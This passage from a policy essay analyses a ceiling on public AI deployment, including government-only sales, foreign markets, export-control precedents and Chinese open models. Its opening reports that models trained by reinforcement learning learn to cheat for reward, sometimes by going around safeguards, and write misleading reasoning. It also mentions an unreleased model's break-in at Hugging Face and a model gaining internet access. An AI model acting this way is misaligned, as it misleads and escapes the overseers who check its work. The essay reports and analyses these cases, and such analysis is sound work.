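By November some of the people building these models no longer expected the public to get them. The employees and others who spoke to Mills gave two technical reasons. First, labs improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is rewarded for success. As models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by going around a safeguard. Second, researchers used to watch for cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models write down less of their reasoning and sometimes write a misleading version.

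Keeping a model inside the lab solves neither problem, and some of Mills's sources thought companies should stop training new models entirely. Unreleased models had already done harm outside the labs, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Futures note's assumption that internal use rarely harms outsiders directly now looks too optimistic.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Several employees were unconvinced and feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried staff are more likely than others to talk to a reporter, so her report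 is better evidence that the debate exists than of how many people are on each side.

The labs had in fact slowed some training during the year:

- On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).
- From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI gave these dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
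- By 25 September Anthropic too had reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.
- Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. This may be the delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced on 30 November.

These pauses limited capability work, which a deployment ceiling would not do. They were also short. The September pause lasted eleven days, or 3% of a year, which would hardly show up in an annual estimate like METR's. But if progress is now twice as fast, a lab that stops training for eleven days loses about as much progress as it would have lost in three weeks at the old rate.

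### Sales, internal use and timing

Anthropic kept training and using its models while it withheld Mythos. This is consistent with the view that a ceiling would move work inside the lab, but people who expect a slowdown would also have predicted it for so short a delay. In the earlier investment model, even a lab with an N of 3 would come out 2.3 ahead if it alone waited four months and lost a third of its sales.

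Anthropic's income also kept growing through 2026. A ceiling is supposed to slow research by reducing a lab's income, so the episodes hardly tested whether a ceiling would have that effect.

They are also weak evidence that withholding a model causes a lab to shift toward internal work. Labs used their newest models in house before release in earlier years too, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A shift would mean that a restriction led a lab to move chips or engineers from products to research, and the little evidence on timing suggests otherwise. According to the leaked investor letter, Anthropic's own share of Claude use was still small in the first half of 2026, when the company was withholding Mythos, and rose sharply only later. It more likely rose because the models had become better at research, although Anthropic also had newer unreleased models by then.

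METR's estimate has a similar problem with timing. The acceleration it measured began around October 2025, about four months before anyone at Anthropic was using Mythos, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the early part. Its 80% figure also covers all AI assistance, including help from models that customers could buy. Nobody has estimated how much slower Anthropic's research would have been with only its public models, which is the figure needed to judge what a withheld model is worth to its owner.

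Both companies went back to selling their best available models when they could. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, when it had good reason to show investors a product people could buy. The labs were still competing for customers in November 2026, though Patel expects leading labs to lose interest in public release as their models get better at research. The debates Mills describes suggest that some of their staff have begun to consider forgoing it.

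Labs could respond quite differently to a long or permanent ceiling than they did in 2026. Anthropic could end its own delay at any time, and neither company had much reason to reorganize around a government restriction that might be lifted within weeks. The training pauses make even the short-term effects hard to isolate, since a lab that did less capability work in September might have been responding to a safety incident rather than to lost sales. Daily records of how Anthropic divided its chips between customers and research in the weeks around the Fable order would be better evidence than anything published so far.

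## When government is the only customer

A ceiling that stops only public deployment would leave labs free to sell the restricted models to the government, much as AT&T's 1956 decree left the company free to supply federal agencies. The American government already gets some models early and buys tailored versions of others, but it pays very little compared with other customers.

### Early access and the Accord

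The June executive order allows up to 30 days for government access, compared with up to 90 in the draft that Trump rejected in May. BGR (2026) notes that some industry officials had pushed for 14. During the 30-day window, the government is the only outside user, but it isn't really a customer. The Federal Register text doesn't mention payment. It makes access subject to nondisclosure and "use" requirements, without specifying whether agencies may use the model in their work or only test it.

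The order resembles what some officials wanted a month earlier. They favored first access to new models without the power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that week, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

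By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers gives the government access to a model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the layers as internal controls, a company team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In December Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month.

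The Accord's controls cover training as well as deployment, so they should apply to a model that only the government can buy. But the auditors report to the company's board, which doesn't have to share the findings with anyone else.

### What the government pays

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's contract ran for two years. That summer the labs also began offering their chatbots to civilian agencies for almost nothing, with OpenAI and Anthropic each charging an agency $1 for a year.

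More companies have since joined. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight firms to put their technology on classified networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that one of them, Reflection, had not yet released a model to the public. So a company can already win defense work without a product on sale to the public.

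The models are mostly adapted commercial ones. Anthropic introduced a government version of Claude in 2025 that refused less often when working with classified material and was better at languages important to intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, added Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

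Government AI tools can lag well behind what the public gets. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where the official couldn't build agents. The problem was the software and rules around the model, so a better model would not have fixed it.

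Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day, so a full $200 million contract is worth a little more than one day of sales. OpenAI would earn as much in less than two days. Poulson, a journalist who covers military technology, has reported on an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command worth $3.5 million, less than the company takes in from its other customers in an hour.

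### Whether the state could replace the public

The government could afford much more. The Intercept puts the Pentagon's budget at nearly $1 trillion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on computing. If research took the same share as in the first half, it came to about $29 billion a year. That is about 3% of the Pentagon's budget, or about a fifth of what the Pentagon spends on research, development and testing. It is also close to the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

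The government could therefore pay one lab's research bill for a year, if Congress agrees, but keeping up with the lab's growth would be harder. Anthropic's computing costs have been quadrupling each year, and at that rate its research computing alone would cost more than $450 billion a year within two years. OpenAI and Google would have research bills too. Government demand could probably sustain a few labs at about their present size, but not the growth that investors and customers now pay for.

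A government might also decide that it needs fewer labs. In the investment model, a training run costs 10 and is worth 3 inside the lab, so the government has to pay at least 7 if nobody else can buy the model. Suppose the best model is worth 20 to the government. It could pay one lab 7 or two labs 14, but three labs would cost 21, more than the model is worth to it. American defense manufacturing went through a similar consolidation. The Pentagon counted 51 major aerospace and defense contractors in the 1990s and five by 2022, after budgets fell and companies merged.

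If internal use is worth 6 instead, each lab needs only 4 from the government, which can then afford three suppliers. If internal use is worth 10, the labs will train models even if the government pays nothing. So the more useful models become for AI research, the less the government has to pay to keep several labs working.

### How defense money steers research

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that 10% more government-funded research led to about 5% to 6% more privately funded research in the same industry or firm. They compared industries across rich countries and also looked at individual French firms. Governments may fund industries that were about to grow anyway, so the economists used changes in defense research spending, which depend largely on wars and politics.

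That is good evidence against the fear that defense contracts crowd out a company's own research, but it doesn't apply easily to frontier labs. For Anthropic, 10% more defense money would be about $10 million a year, while 5% of its annualized first-half spending on research computing is about $650 million, and nobody would expect the first increase to produce the second. A more serious problem is that the companies in the study could usually sell something to civilians. Companies add private money to defense projects partly because the results may be useful in other products, and a ceiling would remove many of those products.

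The American military and space programs bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962, at an average price of about $50, according to figures collected by the economist John Tilton. By 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33 and the government's share to 37%. The government had paid high prices while manufacturers learned to make chips cheaply, and then other customers began buying them. A ceiling on public deployment would allow a similar wider market for AI only if it were temporary.

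How the government writes its contracts also matters. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, Van Reenen and Jun Wong studied an Air Force program for small companies. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted. In newer, open competitions, companies proposed what they thought it might need. The open competitions drew in young firms from civilian markets, many of which had never worked for the military. The economists compared winners with applicants that had narrowly lost, and found that winning an open award made a firm more likely to raise venture capital and to win military contracts outside the program. Winning a conventional award had neither effect, but it made a firm more likely to win another one.

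These firms and awards were small, and a frontier lab has much more money and talent. But the conventional winners look rather like what a government-only lab might become, a company that meets one buyer's specifications well and has little to offer anyone else.

The government can steer research with information as well as money. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese companies that supplied facial recognition to the police. Firms whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance video later wrote more commercial software, because they could reuse the data and trained systems. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts allow a similar exchange. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of records that the outlet sued to get. Under the contracts, the labs can receive military benchmark datasets and briefings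 on missions and threats, partly to inform what they develop and release. One stated hope is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

### What one buyer would ask for

Such guidance would matter more under a ceiling. Suppose a lab can train either a general model, which would earn 14 from the public and 5 from the government, or a model for military and intelligence work, which would earn 4 from the public and 9 from the government. Each costs 10 to train and is worth 3 to the lab for internal use. With both markets open, the lab would net 12 from the general model and 6 from the military one, so it builds the general model. If a ceiling closes the public market, the lab would lose 2 on the general model and net 2 from the military one, so it builds the military model.

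A government-only market would change how labs finish their models more than how they build basic capabilities. Writing code, finding software flaws and carrying out long tasks are valuable to both government and public customers, and these abilities come mostly from the expensive early stages of training. A lab would probably make the same large model and spend more of the later, cheaper training on what the military wanted. It would have less reason to cut serving costs for a mass market or make the model pleasant to talk to.

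The government would also have more bargaining power over price. Once a lab has paid for training, a sole buyer can offer little more than the cost of running the model, particularly if two other labs have similar models. A lab that foresees this will want a contract before it starts training, but if the government pays in advance, it will want to decide what the lab builds.

A lab with other income can refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic did. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic would not sign, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon quickly reached agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of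 the military's classified work had moved to other suppliers by September. A federal judge had overturned one designation in August, but Michael said a second, made under a different law, still stood pending a ruling from an appeals court in Washington.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon among the company's risks. Still, the Pentagon contract was worth only about a day of Anthropic's later revenue, and the company's sales kept growing. A lab with no other customer would have had to accept the Pentagon's terms or shut down.

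The Pentagon also wanted a more obedient model. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document for OpenAI asked for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed agreement doesn't include it. If so, OpenAI was also able to refuse a customer that supplied very little of its income.

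#### Keeping a lead secret

Unlike an ordinary customer, a military customer may object if a supplier advertises how good its product is. An enemy that learns what a model can do may hurry to build its own, and a software flaw is no use for spying once the software's owner has fixed it. The government might therefore oppose a public release even after the original safety reason for a ceiling had gone, because agreeing would mean giving up an advantage.

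States have kept such leads for a long time. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before academics published it, and the agency didn't disclose this until 1997. The economist Daniel Gross studied a larger case, in which the US patent office placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of view, but they also held back its commercial use and later inventions that might have built on it. A model that only the government could use would probably hold back research outside the lab in the same way, but not the lab's own research.

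### When the overseer is the customer

Government-only access has one oversight advantage over purely internal deployment, which is that someone outside the lab uses the model. Officials can test it on their own problems, compare it with a rival lab's and threaten to stop paying. But most of the other people who now check AI models lose access.

| Who wants to examine the model | If anyone can buy it | If only the government can |
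|---|---|---|
| Defense and intelligence officials | Can use it, and may get it early | Can use it and dictate terms to its maker |
| Congress | Its investigators can test it without asking | Depends mainly on what agencies report |
| Courts | People it harms can show how it behaves | Secrecy may stop them proving an agency used it |
| Outside researchers | Can run and publish their own tests | Need clearances and an agency's consent |
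| Journalists | Can try it and talk to its users | Rely on leaks and requests for records |

*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes two recent tests that show what outsiders can learn from models sold to the public. In November the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported that its investigators had posed as attackers and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan a bombing and an attack on the power grid. The evaluator Vals found that leading models chose civilians, ambulances and a real Iranian school as targets in simulated combat. The second test examined military use, and the military would have had little reason to publish it.

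Records requests are a poor substitute. The government redacted the descriptions of new deliverables in the labs' contracts, as well as an entire section of OpenAI's called "System Oversight". A government lawyer first told Biddle's outlet that the document with the "minimal refusal rates" clause was the signed contract, then told it to disregard that statement.

Secrecy also makes it hard for courts to review what the government does. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. The Anthropic dispute was heard in court only because the supplier sued its customer. A lab that depended on the Pentagon for all its income would be much less likely to sue.

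Even the supplier may not know how the military uses its model. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had been used in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

The executive order makes the Pentagon a judge of the models it buys, because the director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models count as covered. The order provides for sharing the NSA's assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't require anyone to report them to Congress. The framework is also unpublished, so outsiders can't see the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon could therefore decide whether a model it wants is too dangerous for others to have, and no outsider could check the decision.

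### The case for it and the case against

Michael, arguing the military's side, says the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, because the leader in AI changes every month, and that the forces need several suppliers at the frontier. Warren quotes him as saying that the May agreements would help the forces "maintain an unfair advantage". This is a good argument for buying the best models early but a weak one for keeping them from everyone else, since the several suppliers he wants can afford to compete largely because the public buys their models.

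Leopold Aschenbrenner made the stronger case for exclusivity in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to determine military power and thought that labs could not protect it from Chinese spies without the government's help. He predicted that the government would eventually run its own project. He also thought that a chain of command and the constitution would check such power better than the judgment of a company's chief executive. His point about theft is hard to dismiss, but his point about checks depends on whether courts and legislators can see enough of the project to oversee it.

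*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI could make it easier to seize power illegally. A leader who wants to do so has always needed soldiers and officials to go along, and some of them refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, a few people with exclusive access to the best systems might not need anyone's cooperation. A model built to refuse its customer as rarely as possible would make such a seizure easier. The paper is about much more capable models than today's. It doesn't claim that the present contracts create this danger, and models that help staff write reports plainly don't.

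*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, raises a more immediate problem. Early-access status can help a lab win contracts, and each lab negotiates alone, so a lab in trouble with the government has little leverage to refuse its requests. The paper contrasts the American scheme with the EU's AI Act, which lets a regulator demand access to models on a published legal basis. The more important difference is probably that the EU regulator isn't buying the models for an army.

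### Safeguards

*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. For a government-only model, that mostly means giving people outside the chain of command a right to inspect it.

Inspectors general already have access to secret programs and could audit how an agency uses a model, but their independence is limited. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds, though he must then explain why to Congress. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

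Congressional committees can demand briefings and withhold money. But in July Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, was still asking Hegseth for the text of the eight classified-network agreements. For the most secret programs, the law lets the secretary share some details with only the committees' chairs and senior minority members. Few of these members could judge a frontier model without expert staff, which is why Davidson and his co-authors want Congress to build its own technical capacity. They also propose that the military buy AI from several providers, so that no single company or official controls all of it.

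Evaluators with security clearances could supply some of that expertise. The embedded evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act would need clearances to examine a model built for classified work, and someone other than the purchasing agency would have to appoint them. Kornbluh objects that even the government's civilian testing center is part of the Commerce Department. RUSI notes that some outside evaluators have started directing their work toward national security agencies, which could make them reluctant to criticize agencies they hope to work for. Cleared evaluators also can't publish what they find, so they need a legal right to take it to Congress without the agency's permission.

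## When deployment moves abroad

Unless lawmakers extend a national ceiling beyond the border, a lab could offer foreign customers a model that it can't offer at home. It could also move its research or data centers to another country. If a foreign market has stricter rules, the lab could keep its products out of that market and sell them elsewhere. Foreign companies could take the customers the lab has to turn away.

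A ceiling on public deployment would mostly move a lab's sales abroad. The lab would have little reason to move its research, which would still be legal where it is.

### Sales to foreign customers

In the earlier model, a training run costs 10, public sales are worth 14 and internal use is worth 3. Suppose 40% of those sales would be abroad. If a block applies only at home, the lab keeps foreign sales worth 5.6, so it will train if the chance of a block is at most 0.83, compared with 0.5 when a block covers all public sales. If internal use is worth 6 instead of 3, the lab trains even when a block at home is certain.

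Until 1986, American law generally barred companies from exporting new drugs that the FDA hadn't approved, so companies made such drugs in foreign factories instead. Congress then allowed exports to 21 countries. An AI lab could get around a similar rule more easily, because copying a model to a foreign server is much quicker than building a factory. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to the company wherever its servers were.

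Foreign sales would also defeat much of the purpose of a ceiling meant to prevent misuse. A criminal abroad can use a model to attack an American hospital as easily as a criminal in Ohio can, and some Americans would find ways to use the foreign service. A government worried about misuse would want its ceiling to cover foreign sales too.

### Foreign suppliers of encryption and satellites

Two American export rules show what can happen when leading companies can't serve a market. The rules let companies sell freely at home but not abroad, the reverse of a ceiling.

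In the 1990s the United States limited the strength of the encryption that companies could export. Strength depends partly on key length, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Before 1996 the government classified products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. It later allowed 56 bits if the manufacturer planned to add a way of recovering the keys.

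*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption, and their average quality was similar to that of American products. But the number of products is weak evidence of sales, and a 1996 government study had found that American software still dominated world markets. The growth of the internet would also have brought new products anyway. A group campaigning against the export controls paid for part of the survey.

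Brokat, a German company that Hoffman and colleagues describe, is better evidence of lost business. It won its first customers by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market for internet banking software, but encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue. American companies had lost sales of other software as well as encryption. A business that can't buy an American lab's best model might also buy its agents and support elsewhere.

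The 1996 study also suggested that the controls may have discouraged American companies from adding better security to their general software. Companies often prefer to make one version for every market, so a strict rule in one large market can affect what customers elsewhere get.

The U.S. government relaxed its limits on encryption exports in January 2000 but still reviewed products before sale, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). A 1999 U.S. Senate bill would have let companies export encryption as strong as what foreign products already offered. A ceiling on AI could work the same way, rising whenever a foreign model reached it. American labs would then never have to sell something worse than what their foreign rivals sold, but the ceiling would hold back only models better than any available abroad.

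Satellite makers seem to have lost more. In 1998 Congress reclassified satellites and their parts as weapons for export purposes (Congressional Research Service, *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*). American companies' average share of commercial satellite manufacturing then fell from 83% to 50%, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, in Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006). The French manufacturer Alcatel's share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, which accounts for roughly a third of the American loss.

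Both the size of the loss and its cause are disputed. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR Free* puts the American share at 63% in 1996 to 1998, well below the other starting figure. Worldwide manufacturing revenue also fell, from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Satellite Today (2000), which said it might be impossible to tell how much of the lost share was due to the controls. CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2008) notes that governments in Europe, Japan, China and India had decided to build up their own satellite industries. Satellite Today (2008) also blamed outsourcing and offshoring.

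The Space Review reported that Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to the rules, which is the clearest sign that the rules mattered. European manufacturers also began building satellites without American parts, which China could then launch. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* cites an estimate that one Chinese launch bid was as much as 40% below those of Western competitors. The rules probably caused a large part of the loss, but not all of it, and they gave foreign companies a reason to stop using American suppliers altogether.

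### Chips that fit under a threshold

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which chips exchange data. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, which computed as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a faster Nvidia chip with a similarly reduced data exchange rate.

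A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), revised the rule. The new limits depended on processing power, so chipmakers could no longer avoid them by slowing data exchange. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 on the government's measure when the relevant limit was 2,400. The government began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025. By January 2026 it was willing to allow some stronger chips under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). One condition capped a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount it had shipped for use in the United States.

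Each redesign sold for months before officials could change the rule. The H20 was also better at running finished models than its score indicated, because it had plenty of fast memory, which the limit did not measure. Labs under a capability threshold would probably do the same, training models to score just below it and improving whatever the tests leave out.

A threshold would also be harder to set for models than for chips. Officials can calculate a chip's score from its specifications, but a model's abilities depend partly on the software around it and on how much computing power a customer gives it. A model that passes the test may therefore exceed the limit a few months later when a skilled customer uses it.

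### Research and data centers abroad

American drug companies moved both sales and research abroad after the 1962 amendments, which also reduced the number of new drugs at home. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared several types of drug and found that from 1962 to 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. He and Louis Lasagna later reported that by 1974, large American companies ran the first human tests of about half of their new compounds abroad, which they had hardly ever done before the mid-1960s.

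Because the FDA controls human trials as well as sales, this move is better evidence about a rule that restricts training or internal use. If Congress passed a rule like that, a lab would have several reasons to stay anyway:

- **Chips.** American export law follows advanced American chips around the world, so a lab that left might still need Washington's permission to use them.
- **Capital.** A lab's investors and cloud suppliers are mostly American, and some of its leases run for decades.
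- **Staff.** California courts generally don't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, so researchers who didn't want to move could join a lab that stayed.
- **Security.** A foreign government would have physical control over the buildings that held the lab's most valuable models, and classified American contracts would be difficult to keep.

A company's legal address and the servers that answer its customers are much easier to move. But a company that changes its address may still be subject to its old government's control. The AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to be bought by Meta. Beijing then opened a review of the deal.

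Labs are already putting data centers abroad for reasons other than avoiding regulation. Foreign sites offer electricity and money, and host governments want computing power on their own soil. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners, including the Emirati company G42, announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, on a campus that may eventually reach five gigawatts. OpenAI announced a smaller project in Norway that July. A lab that later wanted to move some work abroad would therefore have somewhere to put it.

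Current American policy makes such projects easier for American labs. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had created an export control on the weights of advanced closed models in January 2025, and the new rule abolished it. The government can still restrict a particular model, as it did with Claude Fable in June.

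### Late arrivals in Europe

Labs have often released products in the European Union later than elsewhere. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 and to the EU in July. Anthropic's Claude app reached the EU in May 2024, ten months after its American launch. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached it in February 2025, about twelve weeks after its release elsewhere. Meta's license for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, although Europeans could use products that others had built with those models.

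Companies usually blamed the delays on European privacy and competition law or on uncertainty about the rules, though a young company may also have been short of staff or computing power. The delays were as long as many proposed ceilings, and there is no sign that any lab trained a smaller model because of them. But Europe is only one market. If it provides a fifth of a model's public sales and the model sells well for twelve months, the lab in the earlier example loses only 0.7 of its 14 from a three-month delay there. A ceiling in the United States, or in several large markets at once, would put much more pressure on a lab's plans.

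### How far Chinese models could fill the gap

Customers who can't buy a lab's best model might turn to Chinese companies, many of which publish their models' weights. The best open models are now fairly close to the best public closed models in general capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The labs' unreleased models may be further ahead.

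Other measures of the gap differ. In May, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had narrowed to something like weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages.

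Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American government testing centers, describes a simulated attack on a company's network that has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. In another test, the best American models fully exploited about 20 of 41 software flaws, and Kimi K3 exploited none.

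Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later estimated that the best open model was about half a year behind closed ones in this field. The gap may be wider on long tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, cites British tests in which open models trailed by more on a complete hacking operation than on narrow problems. He suspects they handle unfamiliar work worse than their scores suggest.

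These gaps give a rough idea of how long a national ceiling could hold back a capability. If a ceiling froze American public models at the level of Claude Fable 5.2, and open models stayed as far behind as they are now, open models would reach that level in about three months for general use and six or seven months for hacking. Soon after that, customers anywhere could get a better model than the ceiling allowed, and keeping the ceiling longer would mostly reduce American labs' sales.

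Open models might fall further behind, though, partly because of the ceiling. Chinese labs have trained models on the answers of stronger American ones, and they couldn't do that with a model nobody outside the lab can use. Z.AI's next flagship is behind schedule, partly because American labs have become better at preventing this, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article's sources also said that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to foreign computing power.

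Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind American public models when Moonshot published it. If Moonshot released no successor and the American models kept improving at the present pace, the model would be about eight months behind after half a year and about fourteen after a full year. Another Chinese lab might fill the gap, but most of them face the same restrictions.

#### What customers would accept

Many customers don't need the best model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) said in August that Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026), an investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. That is one investor's guess, and the other 5% may be worth far more per query. Price also matters, but less than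 people often assume. Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task in July, about a third as much as Fable 5 but only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Customers can use a Chinese open model without trusting a Chinese company with their data, because they can run the weights on their own machines or use a copy hosted by an American company. For the same reason, open models would be hard to exclude even if the White House framework stopped exempting them.

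A ceiling could also move some users from models with effective safeguards to models without them. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. If American labs had to withhold a strong model with good safeguards, ordinary businesses would lose a safer product, while attackers could use an equally strong open model once one appeared.

The June order on Claude has given foreign governments another reason to seek alternatives to American models, because it showed that Washington could cut off their access overnight. RUSI mentions a European Commission package on technological sovereignty, a British industry coalition that plans a national frontier model, and a Singaporean program that builds on Alibaba's open Qwen models. Few of these projects will come near the frontier soon, but they could still keep customers away from American labs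 after a ceiling ended, as Brokat did in banking.

### Powers that cross the border

Governments can apply a rule to a company's operations abroad. Export controls on AI chips already do this to some extent. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a license just as its parent does. The reminder came after reports that subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia might have obtained advanced chips without a license (Quartz, 2026).

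Renting chips was a bigger gap. BIS had decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in another country. McQue reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) on suspicions that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, had sold such access to Chinese companies.

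The November rule narrows the gap. A supplier now needs a license for advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had about 2.7 times that much. As Morrison Foerster explains, the computing power of linked data centers is counted together, and a license is also needed if a data center starts serving such customers later. Data centers already serving them have 90 days to get a license.

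A deployment ceiling could borrow this design and apply to any company with an American parent, wherever its servers and customers are. Enforcing it would be harder. The chip rule depends on what suppliers know about their customers, and a supplier may not know who is using a distant data center or for what. A model is even easier to move than a chip, and moving it leaves no shipping records.

A government can also set conditions for selling in its market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help, although RUSI notes that labs are reluctant to give a regulator access. But the act generally doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on the market, so the EU has little power over a model that a lab uses only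 in California or Abu Dhabi.

Drug regulators have had a similar problem with foreign trials. The FDA can refuse a drug if it doubts the evidence, so companies have good reason to keep proper records abroad. But the agency rarely inspects foreign trial sites. In 2010 a US government inspector general found that 80% of the drug applications approved in 2008 contained foreign trial data, and that the FDA had inspected 0.7% of foreign trial sites and 1.9% of domestic ones.

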